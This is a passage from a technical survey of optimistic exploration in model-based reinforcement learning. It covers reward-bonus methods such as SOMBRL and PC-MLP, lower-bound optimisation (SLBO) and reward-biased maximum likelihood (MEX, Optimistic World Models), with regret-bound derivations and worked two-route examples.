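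Approximate Thompson sampling did worse than H-UCRL wherever exploration mattered, probably because a single network drawn from the ensemble has to be optimistic along the whole trajectory, while H-UCRL's hallucinated control can be optimistic at each step.

The regret bound does not cover these experiments, since neural networks are not calibrated in general, $\beta_k$ was in practice a setting that trades exploration against reward, and the planner was only approximate.

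## Reward bonuses added to one fitted model

Hallucinated controls remove the search over models, but they give the planner one extra control for every state coordinate. A reward bonus removes the search without adding any controls. The agent plans in a single fitted model, usually the mean prediction, and adds to the reward a term that grows with its epistemic uncertainty:

$$\pi^k=\arg\max_\pi\hat V^\pi_{r+\lambda_ku_k}.$$

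Here $\hat V^\pi_{r+\lambda_ku_k}$ is the value of $\pi$ in the fitted model under the reward $r(s,a)+\lambda_ku_k(s,a)$. The model and the modified reward are known functions, so an ordinary planning oracle can solve the problem. Whether the plan is optimistic depends on the weight $\lambda_k$.

### How large the weight has to be

The simulation lemma gives a sufficient weight. In the version that averages over trajectories in the model, it reads

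$$V^\pi-\hat V^\pi=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{\mathbb E}\bigl[(P-\hat P)V_{h+1}(s_h,a_h)\bigr],$$

where $V_{h+1}$ is the true value of the remaining steps, which lies between 0 and $H$. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Two Gaussian distributions whose centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart have a summed absolute difference of at most $\Delta/\sigma$, and in a calibrated model $\Delta$ is at most $\beta_ku_k$. Each term in the sum is therefore at most $\tfrac12H\beta_ku_k/\sigma$, which gives

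$$V^\pi\le\hat V^\pi+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{\mathbb E}\Bigl[\frac{H\beta_k}{2\sigma}\,u_k(s_h,a_h)\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the planned value with the weight $\lambda_k=H\beta_k/(2\sigma)$. The inequality holds for every policy, including the optimal one, so the highest planned value is at least $V^{\pi^*}$. The factor $H$ appears because a model error leads to the wrong next state, which changes the value by at most the difference between the values of the best and worst next states.

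In the two-route example, the risky route ends in a state worth 0 or 1. These values have a range of 1, so the weight is $\beta_k=2$ and the bonus is 0.31. The planned value is 0.71, the same as H-UCRL's, so the agent takes the risky route. If the true success rate were 0.3 and successes arrived at that rate, the planned value would fall below 0.5 after 22 more tries, and the agent would have earned 4.4 less reward over those tries than on the safe route. With a weight below about 0.65, the bonus would be less than 0.1 and the agent would stay on the safe route, like the greedy agent.

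If all the rewards are ten times larger, the safe route gives 5 and the fitted model values the risky route at 4. A bonus of 0.31 no longer changes the decision, although the problem is otherwise the same. If the bonus weight is also ten times larger, the bonus is 3.1, so the agent values the risky route at 7.1 and takes it.

### Bonuses and confidence sets in finite problems

In finite problems a bonus can reproduce optimistic planning exactly. Extended value iteration chooses, for each state-action pair, the most favourable distribution $p$ in that pair's confidence region. If $\hat p$ stands for the observed frequencies, then

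$$\max_p\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')V(s')+\max_p\sum_{s'}\bigl(p(s')-\hat p(s')\bigr)V(s').$$

The last term is a bonus. In the earlier example, where the next states are worth 8, 5 and 1, the bonus for action 1 is half the radius times the range of the values, or $0.2\times7=1.4$.

Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this equivalence holds for the whole planning problem and for a large family of confidence sets. The original problem is not convex because its constraints are bilinear in two unknowns, how often the agent visits a state-action pair and the probability of the next state. Neu and Pike-Burke replace the product of the two with a single unknown, the frequency of the transition from $(s,a)$ to $s'$. Each confidence constraint involves only one state-action pair, so it becomes convex in the new unknowns.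 The dual of the resulting convex problem is dynamic programming in the fitted model with a reward bonus, and the two problems have the same optimal value.

The shape of the confidence set determines the formula for the bonus. UCRL2's set gives a bonus proportional to the range of the next state's value. If the set instead limits the sum, over next states, of the squared error in each probability divided by its observed frequency, the bonus is proportional to the standard deviation of that value. For action 1 the range is 7 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. If the exact bonus is hard to compute, the agent can use any upper bound on it. The regret is then at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's actual path, plus a term of order $H\sqrt{T}$ for chance variation, where $T=KH$ is the number of steps.

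This makes the proof simple, because the statistical part only has to show that the true transition probabilities lie in the set. However, the resulting regret bound is larger than the best possible one by a factor of $\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of states. UCB-VI, which Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017, avoids this factor by choosing its bonus directly. Its bonus only has to cover the error in one number, the average value of the next state, instead of the error in the whole distribution. The proof is harder because the agent estimates the next state's value from the same data it uses to estimate the transition probabilities.

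*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a specially designed bonus for finite problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. It proves a regret bound over $K$ episodes of order $\sqrt{SAK}+S^8A^3$, up to logarithms. The bound does not depend on the horizon, and the term that grows with $K$ matches the lower bound for single-step tasks. With ten states and four actions, however, the constant term is 6.4 billion. Since the agent can lose at most 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative until it has run that many episodes.

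A bonus can also save computation. Qian (2018), in *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization*, studies a single run without resets. The agent knows a limit $c$ on how much more the best policy can earn in the long run from one state than from another, and this limit takes the place of the horizon. Qian's algorithm, SCAL+, plans in the fitted model with a bonus. Its regret bound is of order $c\sqrt{S'SAT}$, where $S'$ is the largest number of states that the agent can reach in one step. This matches the bound for SCAL, an earlier algorithm that plans over a confidence set, and Qian reports that SCAL+ needs much less computation. A second version, C-SCAL+, handles continuous states, and Qian describes it as the first implementable algorithm with a regret guarantee for that setting.

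### Where the equivalence stops

Neu and Pike-Burke extend their result to linear problems, in which the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. If each state-action pair has its own confidence region, the equivalence still holds and gives a bonus proportional to $u_k(s,a)$. The resulting algorithm is LSVI-UCB, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$.

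A tighter confidence set constrains the weight matrix as a whole, so one choice of matrix determines the errors at every state. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$ for $d$ features. But Neu and Pike-Burke could not rewrite the planning problem as a convex one. The planner has to maximise a convex function over an ellipsoid, which is intractable in general. Optimism in linear bandits leads to the same kind of problem.

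In the two-corridor example, one unknown number $w$ sets the odds at every gate, but separate bonuses ignore this link between the gates. The best single model gives a value of 0.41. Suppose the fitted model has $w=0.45$ and the uncertainty at each gate is 0.35. If the bonus at each gate is the uncertainty times the true range of values there, the planned value is 0.725, the same as when the planner chooses $w$ separately at each gate. If the bonus is the uncertainty times the largest possible total reward, which is 1, the planned value rises to about 0.78. Both plans are optimistic, but they rely on values at the gates that no single model allows together, and H-UCRL's plans can do the same.

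In the kernelised nonlinear regulator (KNR), too, a bonus gives only an upper bound on the optimistic value. In the linear-quadratic regulator, Abeille and Lazaric's relaxation comes closer to making a bonus equivalent to optimistic planning. Its cost includes the uncertainty bonus $-\mu\beta u(s,a)^2$, but the planner still has the extra control $v$.

### SOMBRL

Sukhija and colleagues apply the bonus to nonlinear dynamics in an algorithm called SOMBRL, short for Scalable and Optimistic Model-Based RL. In episode $k$ the agent chooses the policy that maximises

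$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)+\lambda_k\|u_k(s_h,a_h)\|\Bigr],\qquad s_{h+1}=\mu_k(s_h,a_h)+\epsilon_h,$$

where $u_k$ has one entry for each state coordinate. With $\lambda_k=0$ this is greedy planning in the mean model, and with a very large $\lambda_k$ the agent ignores the task and only explores.

The theory assumes that the dynamics and all policies are continuous, that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the noise is Gaussian with known variance. It also assumes dynamics smooth enough for a Gaussian process model to be calibrated, with a known limit on their size. Under these assumptions the optimism lemma holds with

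$$\lambda_k=\frac{C\,H\,(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta_{k-1}}{\sigma},$$

where $C$ is the larger of $R_{\max}$ and a bound on the kernel. With high probability, the true value of every policy then differs from its value in the mean model by at most $\lambda_k$ times the total uncertainty that the policy meets. The lemma works in both directions. Adding the uncertainty term gives an optimistic estimate, while subtracting it gives a cautious one, which Sukhija and colleagues suggest for learning safely or from a fixed set of data.

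Let $U$ be the average total uncertainty that $\pi^k$ meets in the real environment, and $\hat U$ the same quantity in the model. By optimism, the loss in the episode is at most

$$\bigl(\hat V^{\pi^k}-V^{\pi^k}\bigr)+\lambda_k\hat U.$$

The lemma bounds the difference in brackets by $\lambda_kU$. To replace $\hat U$ with $U$, Sukhija and colleagues treat the uncertainty itself as a reward and apply the lemma again, which gives $\hat U\le U+\lambda_kU$. The loss is therefore at most $(2\lambda_k+\lambda_k^2)U$. The $\lambda_k^2$ term appears because the model can be wrong about how much bonus the policy will collect.

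Sukhija and colleagues bound the sum of $U$ over $K$ episodes by a multiple of $H\sqrt{K\gamma_K}$, where $\gamma_K$ is the maximum information gain. Since $\lambda_k$ grows like $H\sqrt{\gamma_K}$, its square contributes $H^2\gamma_K$, and the regret is of order

$$H^3\,\gamma_K^{3/2}\sqrt K.$$

The bound for LC3, the optimistic planner of Kakade and colleagues, is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_K}$, and by a further factor of about $H^{3/2}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

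For very smooth dynamics the extra factor is only a power of $\log K$, but for rougher ones it is larger. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness $\nu$ and $d$ input coordinates, $\gamma_K$ grows like $K^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ up to logarithms. SOMBRL's bound then grows more slowly than $K$ only if $\nu > d$, while for LC3 $\nu > d/2$ is enough. Practitioners often use $\nu = 5/2$. The simulated humanoid robot in the SOMBRL experiments has 67 state coordinates and 21 action coordinates, so $\nu$ would have to be above 88 for SOMBRL's bound to grow more slowly than $K$, and above 44 for LC3's.

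If the noise is not Gaussian, the agent plans with the smooth function closest to the mean prediction, which it finds by solving a quadratic program. The resulting regret bound avoids the factor $\beta_K^H$ that appears in the bound for H-UCRL, the method that uses hallucinated controls. However, the weight $\lambda_k$ contains a constant raised to the power $H-1$, so the bound can still be exponential in the horizon.

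Sukhija and colleagues also prove bounds with the same $\gamma^{3/2}\sqrt K$ form for discounted rewards and for a single run without resets. In the discounted case, the episodes have to get slowly longer. In the single run, the agent replans only after it has gathered a fixed amount of information.

### The weight in theory and in practice

The weight in the theorem is very large. With rewards and a kernel that are at most 1, episodes of 200 steps, three state coordinates, $\beta_{k-1}=2$ and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the formula gives a weight of about 11,000. The bonus for a single step would exceed the largest possible reward for that step until the uncertainty fell below 1/11,000, so the agent would do almost nothing but explore for a very long time.

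In practice Sukhija and colleagues choose the weight by experiment. With Gaussian processes they used a constant weight of 10. With neural networks on simulated robots and video games they tuned it automatically by comparing the current policy with a slowly updated copy of itself, raising the weight when the current policy chose actions with less uncertainty than the copy did. On a real radio-controlled car they started with a weight of 0.5 and lowered it in equal steps to 0 by the tenth episode, after which the agent planned greedily. In the theory the weight never falls, because $\beta_k$ only grows, so the experiments test whether a bonus helps rather than the regret bound.

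The Gaussian process experiments used two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car). SOMBRL did better than greedy planning, PETS and H-UCRL on both. It trained in 30 minutes on the pendulum, compared with 90 for H-UCRL, and in about 14 minutes on Mountain Car, compared with about 32. Sukhija and colleagues attribute H-UCRL's lower reward to the difficulty of its planning problem.

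The experiments on larger tasks added the bonus to existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms, used the disagreement among five networks as the uncertainty, and ran five random seeds per task. For simulated robots from the DeepMind Control benchmark, the base algorithm was MBPO, which trains a policy partly on data generated by its model. The version with the bonus did best on every task in the main comparison. It also solved Mountain Car and a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, where the greedy versions failed.

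For tasks where the agent saw only images, Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to Dreamer, which trains its policy inside a learned model of compressed images. The bonus made little difference on most tasks. It helped on a task that involved spinning an object with a finger, and on the Atari game Venture, where Dreamer alone never scored. When they penalised large actions in the finger and pole-balancing tasks, Dreamer alone failed at both, and the version with the bonus earned much more reward. The bonus increased the time for 100,000 steps only from 42 minutes to 46.

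The car had to park with a drifting turn. Its base algorithm, by Rothfuss and colleagues, trains neural networks with a rough physics simulation as prior knowledge. With the bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 real episodes. Without it, the algorithm succeeded in only one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was. This difference depended heavily on the reward, which Sukhija and colleagues had made much sparser than in the original work. In simulation with the original reward, the two versions did equally well.

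### PC-MLP

Song and Sun (2021), in *PC-MLP*, had already shown that a bonus and a planning oracle are enough for the KNR. Their algorithm keeps every policy it has planned, a collection they call the policy cover. In each iteration it runs policies from the cover to collect fresh data and fits the model to these data, so the model has to be accurate wherever any past policy goes. The bonus after $n$ iterations is

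$$\min\Bigl\{2c\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\Sigma_n^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\;H\Bigr\},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_n$ is $\lambda I$ plus the sum, over all policies in the cover, of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ along each policy's path. The constant $c$ scales with $H/\sigma$, for the reason given by the simulation lemma. The cap at $H$ is harmless, because no model error at one step can change the total reward by more than $H$.

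If each average in $\hat\Sigma_n$ is estimated from $m$ samples, its error is about $1/\sqrt m$, and the errors of $N$ policies can add up to $N/\sqrt m$. This sum must be small compared with $\lambda$, so $m$ must be of order $N^2$. Fitting the model takes a similar number of samples. The algorithm needs $N$ of order $1/\epsilon^2$ to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, so it uses about $N^3$ samples, or $1/\epsilon^6$. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times for an algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt K$. If the agent explored first and then always followed the policy it found, its regret would grow like $K^{6/7}$. The bound also contains $H^{18}$, which is $10^{18}$ for episodes of ten steps.

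Wang and Li say PC-MLP misses the $\sqrt K$ rate because of this extra sampling. Bonuses do not require it, since SOMBRL reuses all its past transitions and reaches that rate. PC-MLP needs it because its proof relies on fresh samples from the cover, which allow the agent to fit the model by simple gradient descent. With a stronger assumption about fitting, the same algorithm also works for linear problems.

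Song and Sun tested a different version from the one they analysed. In the theory, the same features $\phi$ predict the next state and define the bonus. In the experiments, a trained neural network predicts the next state, while the features for the bonus come from another network that keeps its random initial weights. Wang and Li point out this mismatch. The bonus therefore measures how well the data cover the space of random features, and it could be almost zero for a state where the trained model is inaccurate.

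Random features are still useful because they take little compute and need no training. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses them to calculate its bonus, with a closed formula, for tasks in which the agent may never see the same state twice.

Song and Sun compared PC-MLP with three other model-based algorithms on Mountain Car and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing up. Both tasks gave a reward only at the goal and penalised effort. PC-MLP reached the best possible performance within a few model updates, and the others failed completely. Song and Sun had given one of these, PETS, the true dynamics, so model error cannot explain its failure. The bonus may therefore also help by leading the planner step by step towards a distant goal.

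PC-MLP was also tested on ten standard tasks with frequent rewards, using 200,000 real steps, against ten algorithms from an earlier benchmark. It had the highest average score in five tasks. Its largest lead was in Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, where it scored about 1,870 against 310 for the best earlier method. In one swimming task it scored half as much as the best method. All results are averages over four random seeds.

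### Exploring without a reward function

A bonus can guide the agent even when the task has no reward. Song and Sun placed a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with only a small reward for moving. The robot soon covered the whole maze with the bonus, but not with random exploration. Sukhija and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises uncertainty alone, the largest total uncertainty that any policy could still encounter after $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_K^3/K}$.

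Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021), in *MobILE*, use optimism to learn from an expert's example. The agent sees the states that the expert visited but not the actions, so while imitating it must also explore the dynamics to learn how to reach those states. MobILE trains the policy to visit states in the same proportions as the expert, with optimism about the dynamics built into the objective. Kidambi and colleagues prove performance guarantees for several classes of dynamics.

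### Do bonuses explore too much?

The exact bonus for finite problems depends on how much the values of the possible next states differ. If all the next states are equally good, the bonus is zero. SOMBRL and PC-MLP replace this difference with the largest possible total reward, so the agent also receives a bonus for uncertainty that cannot affect the reward.

Suppose the two-route example had a third route that always gives 0.2 and ends in either a red room or a blue room, with unknown odds. Optimistic planning never takes this route, because its value is 0.2 under every model. If the odds are even, the uncertainty after $n$ tries is about $0.5/\sqrt n$. An agent with a bonus weight of 2 keeps taking the route until $0.2+1/\sqrt n$ drops to 0.7, the value of a well-explored risky route. It takes the route four times and loses 2 in total reward. With a weight of 10, it takes the route a hundred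 times and loses 50.

These losses are limited because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and the regret bounds already include them, but they have no limit if the bonus also measures noise. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that in a noisy environment some bonuses, such as those based on prediction error, may never fade and may keep drawing the agent back to states it has already learned about.

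If the risky route in the two-route example succeeds 30 per cent of the time, its outcome has a standard deviation of 0.46 however often the agent tries it. A bonus of twice this number always makes the risky route look better than the safe one, so the agent loses 0.2 in every episode, or 200 over a thousand episodes, compared with 4.4 for a bonus based on the standard error. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics, fall to zero once the agent knows the dynamics well enough.

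A bonus that shrinks with repeated observations can still reward uninformative behaviour, because a rare observation need not tell the agent anything about the dynamics. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which the agent can inspect an alarm, which is informative, or watch a display of randomly varying labels. Its bonus for seeing a label is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has seen that label before. After an inspection the agent sees few different labels, while the display keeps showing more of them, so watching it earns a larger total bonus. Over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

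Even a well-founded bonus needs a suitable weight. Song and Sun found that a weight of 1 was too small for Mountain Car, where the agent behaved exactly as it did without a bonus. The same weight was too large for Walker2D, where the agent explored so much that it did the task less well, but a weight of 0.1 did better than no bonus. Sukhija and colleagues report that plain Dreamer learned faster than Dreamer with the bonus on a harder version of Reacher and on a task of turning an object with a finger. They suspect that the automatically set weight was too high.

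Part of the difficulty is that a bonus raises the reward at every uncertain step in every episode. Wang and Li instead add random noise centred on the true reward, which raises the reward in some episodes and lowers it in others.

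## Fitting the model and the policy to one objective

Confidence sets, hallucinated controls and reward bonuses all need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty at every state and action, and neural networks do not provide reliable ones. Some methods avoid these estimates by having the agent search for the pair of model and policy with the highest score. The score rises with the reward that the model predicts for the policy and falls with the model's error on the data.

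### A lower bound on the real value

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, start from the value $\hat V^\pi$ that a model predicts for a policy and subtract a discrepancy term $D$, which limits how far off the prediction can be:

$$V^\pi\ge\hat V^\pi-D(\hat P,\pi).$$

They consider infinite-horizon tasks, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If the real dynamics $f$ and the model $\hat f$ are both deterministic, the simulation lemma becomes

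$$\hat V^\pi-V^\pi=\kappa\,\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[\hat V^\pi(\hat f(s,a))-\hat V^\pi(f(s,a))\bigr],\qquad\kappa=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where the average runs over the states that $\pi$ visits in the real environment. Suppose that the predicted value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. The value error is then at most $\kappa L$ times the model's average prediction error along the policy's own path.

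The agent cannot use this directly, because it would need new real data for every policy it considered. Luo and colleagues therefore allow only policies close to $\pi_k$, the policy that collected the latest data. Their distance $d(\pi,\pi_k)$ is the average square root of the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, and it may be at most $\delta$. (The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.) Close policies visit similar states, so the discrepancy can be

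$$D=\kappa L\,\mathbb E_{\pi_k}\bigl[\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\|\bigr]+2\kappa^2\delta B,$$

where $B$ bounds the size of a state. The agent can estimate the average from its data. The term with $\delta$ is the price of using another policy's data, and it is steep. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=B=1$ and rewards of at most 1, it exceeds the largest possible total reward unless $\delta$ is below about 0.005.

The proof of improvement also needs $D$ to be zero for a perfect model. Luo and colleagues get this by replacing $B$ with the model's largest error at any state. But that maximum covers states without data, so estimating it is about as hard as estimating the model's uncertainty, which the method was meant to avoid.

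### Why the policy never gets worse

In each iteration, the algorithm chooses

$$(\pi_{k+1},\hat P_{k+1})=\arg\max_{\pi,\hat P}\;\hat V^\pi-D_{\pi_k}(\hat P,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

One candidate is the current policy $\pi_k$ paired with the true model. Its score is exactly $V^{\pi_k}$, because the true model has zero discrepancy. The chosen pair scores at least as much, and the real value of its policy $\pi_{k+1}$ is at least the pair's score. Hence $V^{\pi_{k+1}}\ge V^{\pi_k}$.

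The values therefore never fall, and converge to the value of a local maximum. If a policy near the limit were better, then in some late iteration that policy and the true model would have beaten the chosen pair. With finite data, about $1/\epsilon$ iterations of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ trajectories each produce a policy that no nearby policy beats by more than $\epsilon$. These results assume that the model class contains the true dynamics and that the agent can solve the maximisation in every iteration.

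The guarantee does not bound regret, because the score is a lower bound on the value of the policy the agent runs, and that policy can be far worse than the best one. In optimistic planning, by contrast, the plan's value is at least the true optimum.

On the two routes, an agent that always takes the safe route is already at a local maximum, because every policy that sometimes takes the risky route has infinite KL divergence from its current one. The agent may therefore consider only its current policy, and it loses 0.2 per episode, as the greedy agent does. Random policies avoid this problem but can still fail to improve in long tasks. In a combination lock with 20 steps, raising the probability of every correct action from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the success rate only from one in a million to one in 27,000, so the random policy counts as a local maximum for any practical $\epsilon$.

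Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as a form of optimism, because it picks the most favourable of the models that fit. Data from the safe route do not constrain the risky one, so the model can give the risky route a success probability of 1. Only the limit on the policy's distance, which makes the guarantee valid, keeps the agent from acting on this estimate and exploring the risky route.

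### What SLBO keeps of the theory

The practical algorithm, Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO), drops the limit on how far the policy can move. It also trains the model only to predict well, without adjusting it to raise the predicted value. Luo and colleagues say this removes the optimism. They had tried to keep it, but it made training unstable and generally did not help. SLBO explores by adding noise to its actions and rewarding the policy for randomness.

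SLBO does keep two ideas from the theory. It measures prediction error by the distance between states, as the bound suggests, instead of the usual squared distance. It also alternates between updating the model and the policy, running 20 cycles of 100 model updates and 40 policy updates after every 10,000 real steps. Luo and colleagues think this alternation stops the policy from exploiting the errors of one fixed model.

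The experiments ran SLBO on five simulated robots, with episodes of 500 steps and ten random seeds. After one million real steps, it did better than two model-free algorithms, SAC and TRPO, and a standard model-based version of TRPO. Its performance at that point matched or beat what model-free TRPO reached after eight million steps. SAC overtook it on one task, the four-legged Ant, after two million steps. SLBO did much worse on four of the robots when trained with the squared error. These tasks reward steady progress, so they are a weak test of exploration.

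*Mismatched No More* (2021) later removed the restriction to nearby policies by giving a lower bound on the return that holds for all policies. It trains the model and the policy together to raise this bound. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from the model's, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. An algorithm loosely based on this bound matched earlier methods and did better on some hard exploration tasks.

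### Biasing the likelihood towards high rewards

The other way to combine fit and reward is almost four decades older than SLBO. It starts from an observation about greedy agents, which Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, retrace. In the long run, a greedy agent's model becomes correct about the policy it follows. Let $J(P,\pi)$ be the long-run average reward of $\pi$ under dynamics $P$, and let $J^*(P)$ be the highest average reward under $P$. If the agent settles on the model $\hat P$ and its best policy $\hat\pi$, then

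$$J^*(\hat P)=J(\hat P,\hat\pi)=J(P,\hat\pi)\le J^*(P).$$

The remaining errors are therefore always pessimistic. In the two-route example, the greedy agent ends with a model in which the best policy earns 0.5, while the real optimum is 0.7.

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, added a bias in the opposite direction. In one common form, the agent chooses the model that maximises

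$$w_t\,J^*(\hat P)+\sum\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where the sum runs over all past transitions and $w_t$ is a weight. The agent then follows the best policy for that model. Maximising the reward within a confidence set is the constrained form of the same trade-off.

The weight has to grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps $t$. Because it grows more slowly than the data, the model still becomes correct about the policy that the agent follows. Because it grows without limit, the model's optimal reward ends up at least as high as the true one. Together these give

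$$J^*(P)\le J^*(\hat P)=J(\hat P,\hat\pi)=J(P,\hat\pi)\le J^*(P),$$

so all the terms are equal and $\hat\pi$ is optimal. The argument concerns only the limit. An agent could satisfy it and still lose a great deal of reward on the way.

### Reward bias on two routes

With four successes in ten tries of the risky route, the score for a success probability $p$ is

$$w\max(0.5,\,p)+4\log p+6\log(1-p).$$

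The cost of any value of $p$ is how far its log-likelihood falls below that of the best fit, 0.4.

With a weight of 5, the best value of $p$ above one half is 0.525. It lowers the log-likelihood by 0.31 and scores $5\times0.525-0.31=2.31$. Keeping $p$ at 0.4 and taking the safe route scores $5\times0.5=2.5$, so the agent stays on the safe route. With a weight of 10, the best value is $p=\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$. It lowers the log-likelihood by 1.11 and scores 5.22, against 5 for the safe route, so the agent takes the risky route.

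The switch happens at a weight of about 8.1, where the fitted probability jumps from 0.4 to 0.595. No weight gives a value in between, although a confidence interval with an upper limit of 0.55 would make the agent take the risky route.

With a fixed weight of 10, the agent's next try of the risky route fails with probability 0.3, and after a failure it returns to the safe route and never leaves it. With Kumar and Becker's growing weight, it tries the risky route again once the weight passes about 12.3.

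### Regret bounds for finite and linear problems

Mete and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm with a regret bound for finite problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The agent replans at intervals that double in length, with the weight

$$w_t=a\log(t^bS^2A),\qquad b>2,\quad a>\frac{S^3A}{2\,p_{\min}\Delta}.$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability and $\Delta$ is the gap in average reward between the best and second-best policies. The expected regret after $T$ steps is of order $\log T$.

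The proof defines a policy's index as the highest score that any model achieves with that policy. With high probability, the index of an optimal policy stays above a fixed fraction of $w_tJ^*(P)$. The index of a worse policy falls below this level once the agent has tried each of the policy's state-action pairs a number of times proportional to $w_t$. Since $w_t$ grows like $\log t$, the agent spends on the order of $\log T$ steps on worse policies.

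The factor in front of $\log T$ grows like $S^8A^2/(p_{\min}\Delta^3)$, and with ten states and four actions $S^8A^2$ alone is 1.6 billion. The algorithm also needs the set of impossible transitions, a lower bound on $p_{\min}$ and, to set the weight, a lower bound on the gap. In the two-route example, with three states, two actions, $p_{\min}=0.3$ and $\Delta=0.2$, the formula gives a weight above 3,300 after ten tries, although 8.1 is enough. If the risky route succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, the agent would take it about 5,400 times before giving up, compared with 3,100 for UCRL2. In simulations, the algorithm nevertheless had lower regret than UCRL2 and a version of Thompson sampling.

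Mete and colleagues report that the linear bandit algorithm in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) has regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$. They also trace Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári's $\sqrt T$ bound for linear-quadratic control to earlier work on reward-biased estimation.

### Maximize to Explore

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, extended the approach to general model classes and proved a regret bound that doesn't depend on a gap. Their algorithm, MEX, chooses in each episode the model and policy that maximise

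$$w\,V_{\hat P}^\pi+\ell(\hat P),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of all past transitions. The weight $w$ is the same in every episode, so the agent does not have to adjust it in an inner loop, as it would to enforce a confidence set exactly.

The proof splits the loss in episode $k$ at the planned value $\tilde V^k$. The true model $P$ is one of the candidates, so

$$V^{\pi^*}-\tilde V^k\le\frac{\ell(\hat P^k)-\ell(P)}{w}.$$

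Let $E_k$ be the chosen model's total error on the policies of earlier episodes. A model with a large error rarely fits the data better than the true model. With high probability, the chosen model's log-likelihood exceeds the true model's by at most $c\,(L-E_k)$, where $c$ is a constant and $L=H\log(H/\delta)+\log|\mathcal M|$ for a class $\mathcal M$ of models. The plan therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most $cL/w$.

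The remaining part of the loss is the overestimate $\tilde V^k-V^{\pi^k}$. Liu and colleagues assume that the problem has a low generalised eluder coefficient $d$, which measures how badly a model can mispredict a new policy after fitting the earlier ones. Summed over $K$ episodes, the overestimates are then at most

$$\frac cw\sum_kE_k+\frac{dw}{4c},$$

plus smaller terms. When the two parts are added, the errors $E_k$ cancel, which leaves $cLK/w+dw/(4c)$. A small weight makes the plans too pessimistic and a large one makes them too optimistic. The choice $w=\sqrt{LK/d}$ balances the two and gives regret of order $\sqrt{dLK}$.

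In the two-route example, with $K=1{,}000$, $d=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 candidate success rates, the weight is about 83, and the agent takes the risky route at once. If the true success rate were 0.3, it would abandon that route after about 45 more tries and lose 9, compared with 7.4 for the optimistic agent with a 90 per cent interval. But the agent has to know $K$ and $d$ in advance, and the model class has to contain the true model.

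For neural networks, Liu and colleagues replace the exact maximisation with gradient steps. They change the model's parameters to raise the probability of imagined transitions that turn out better than the agent expected. Their model-based version differs from MBPO only in this extra gradient. It did consistently better than MBPO across five random seeds on simulated robots rewarded only for reaching a target speed. It also learned faster on the harder standard tasks.

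*Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* (2025) develops the idea into actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value. *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) applies it to model-based learning in games with several agents.

### Optimistic World Models

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, add a reward bias to DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn from images and train their policies inside a learned model. The new term in the model's training, the optimistic dynamics loss, is

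$$-\alpha\sum_\ell A_\ell\log\hat P(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)-\eta\sum_\ell\mathcal H_\ell.$$

The advantage $A_\ell$ is the imagined return minus the agent's estimate of the return from state $s_\ell$. The loss raises the model's probability of that transition if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The entropy $\mathcal H_\ell$ measures how spread out the model's prediction is, and rewarding it keeps the model from putting all its probability on one lucky outcome. The model is still trained with the usual loss for fitting real data.

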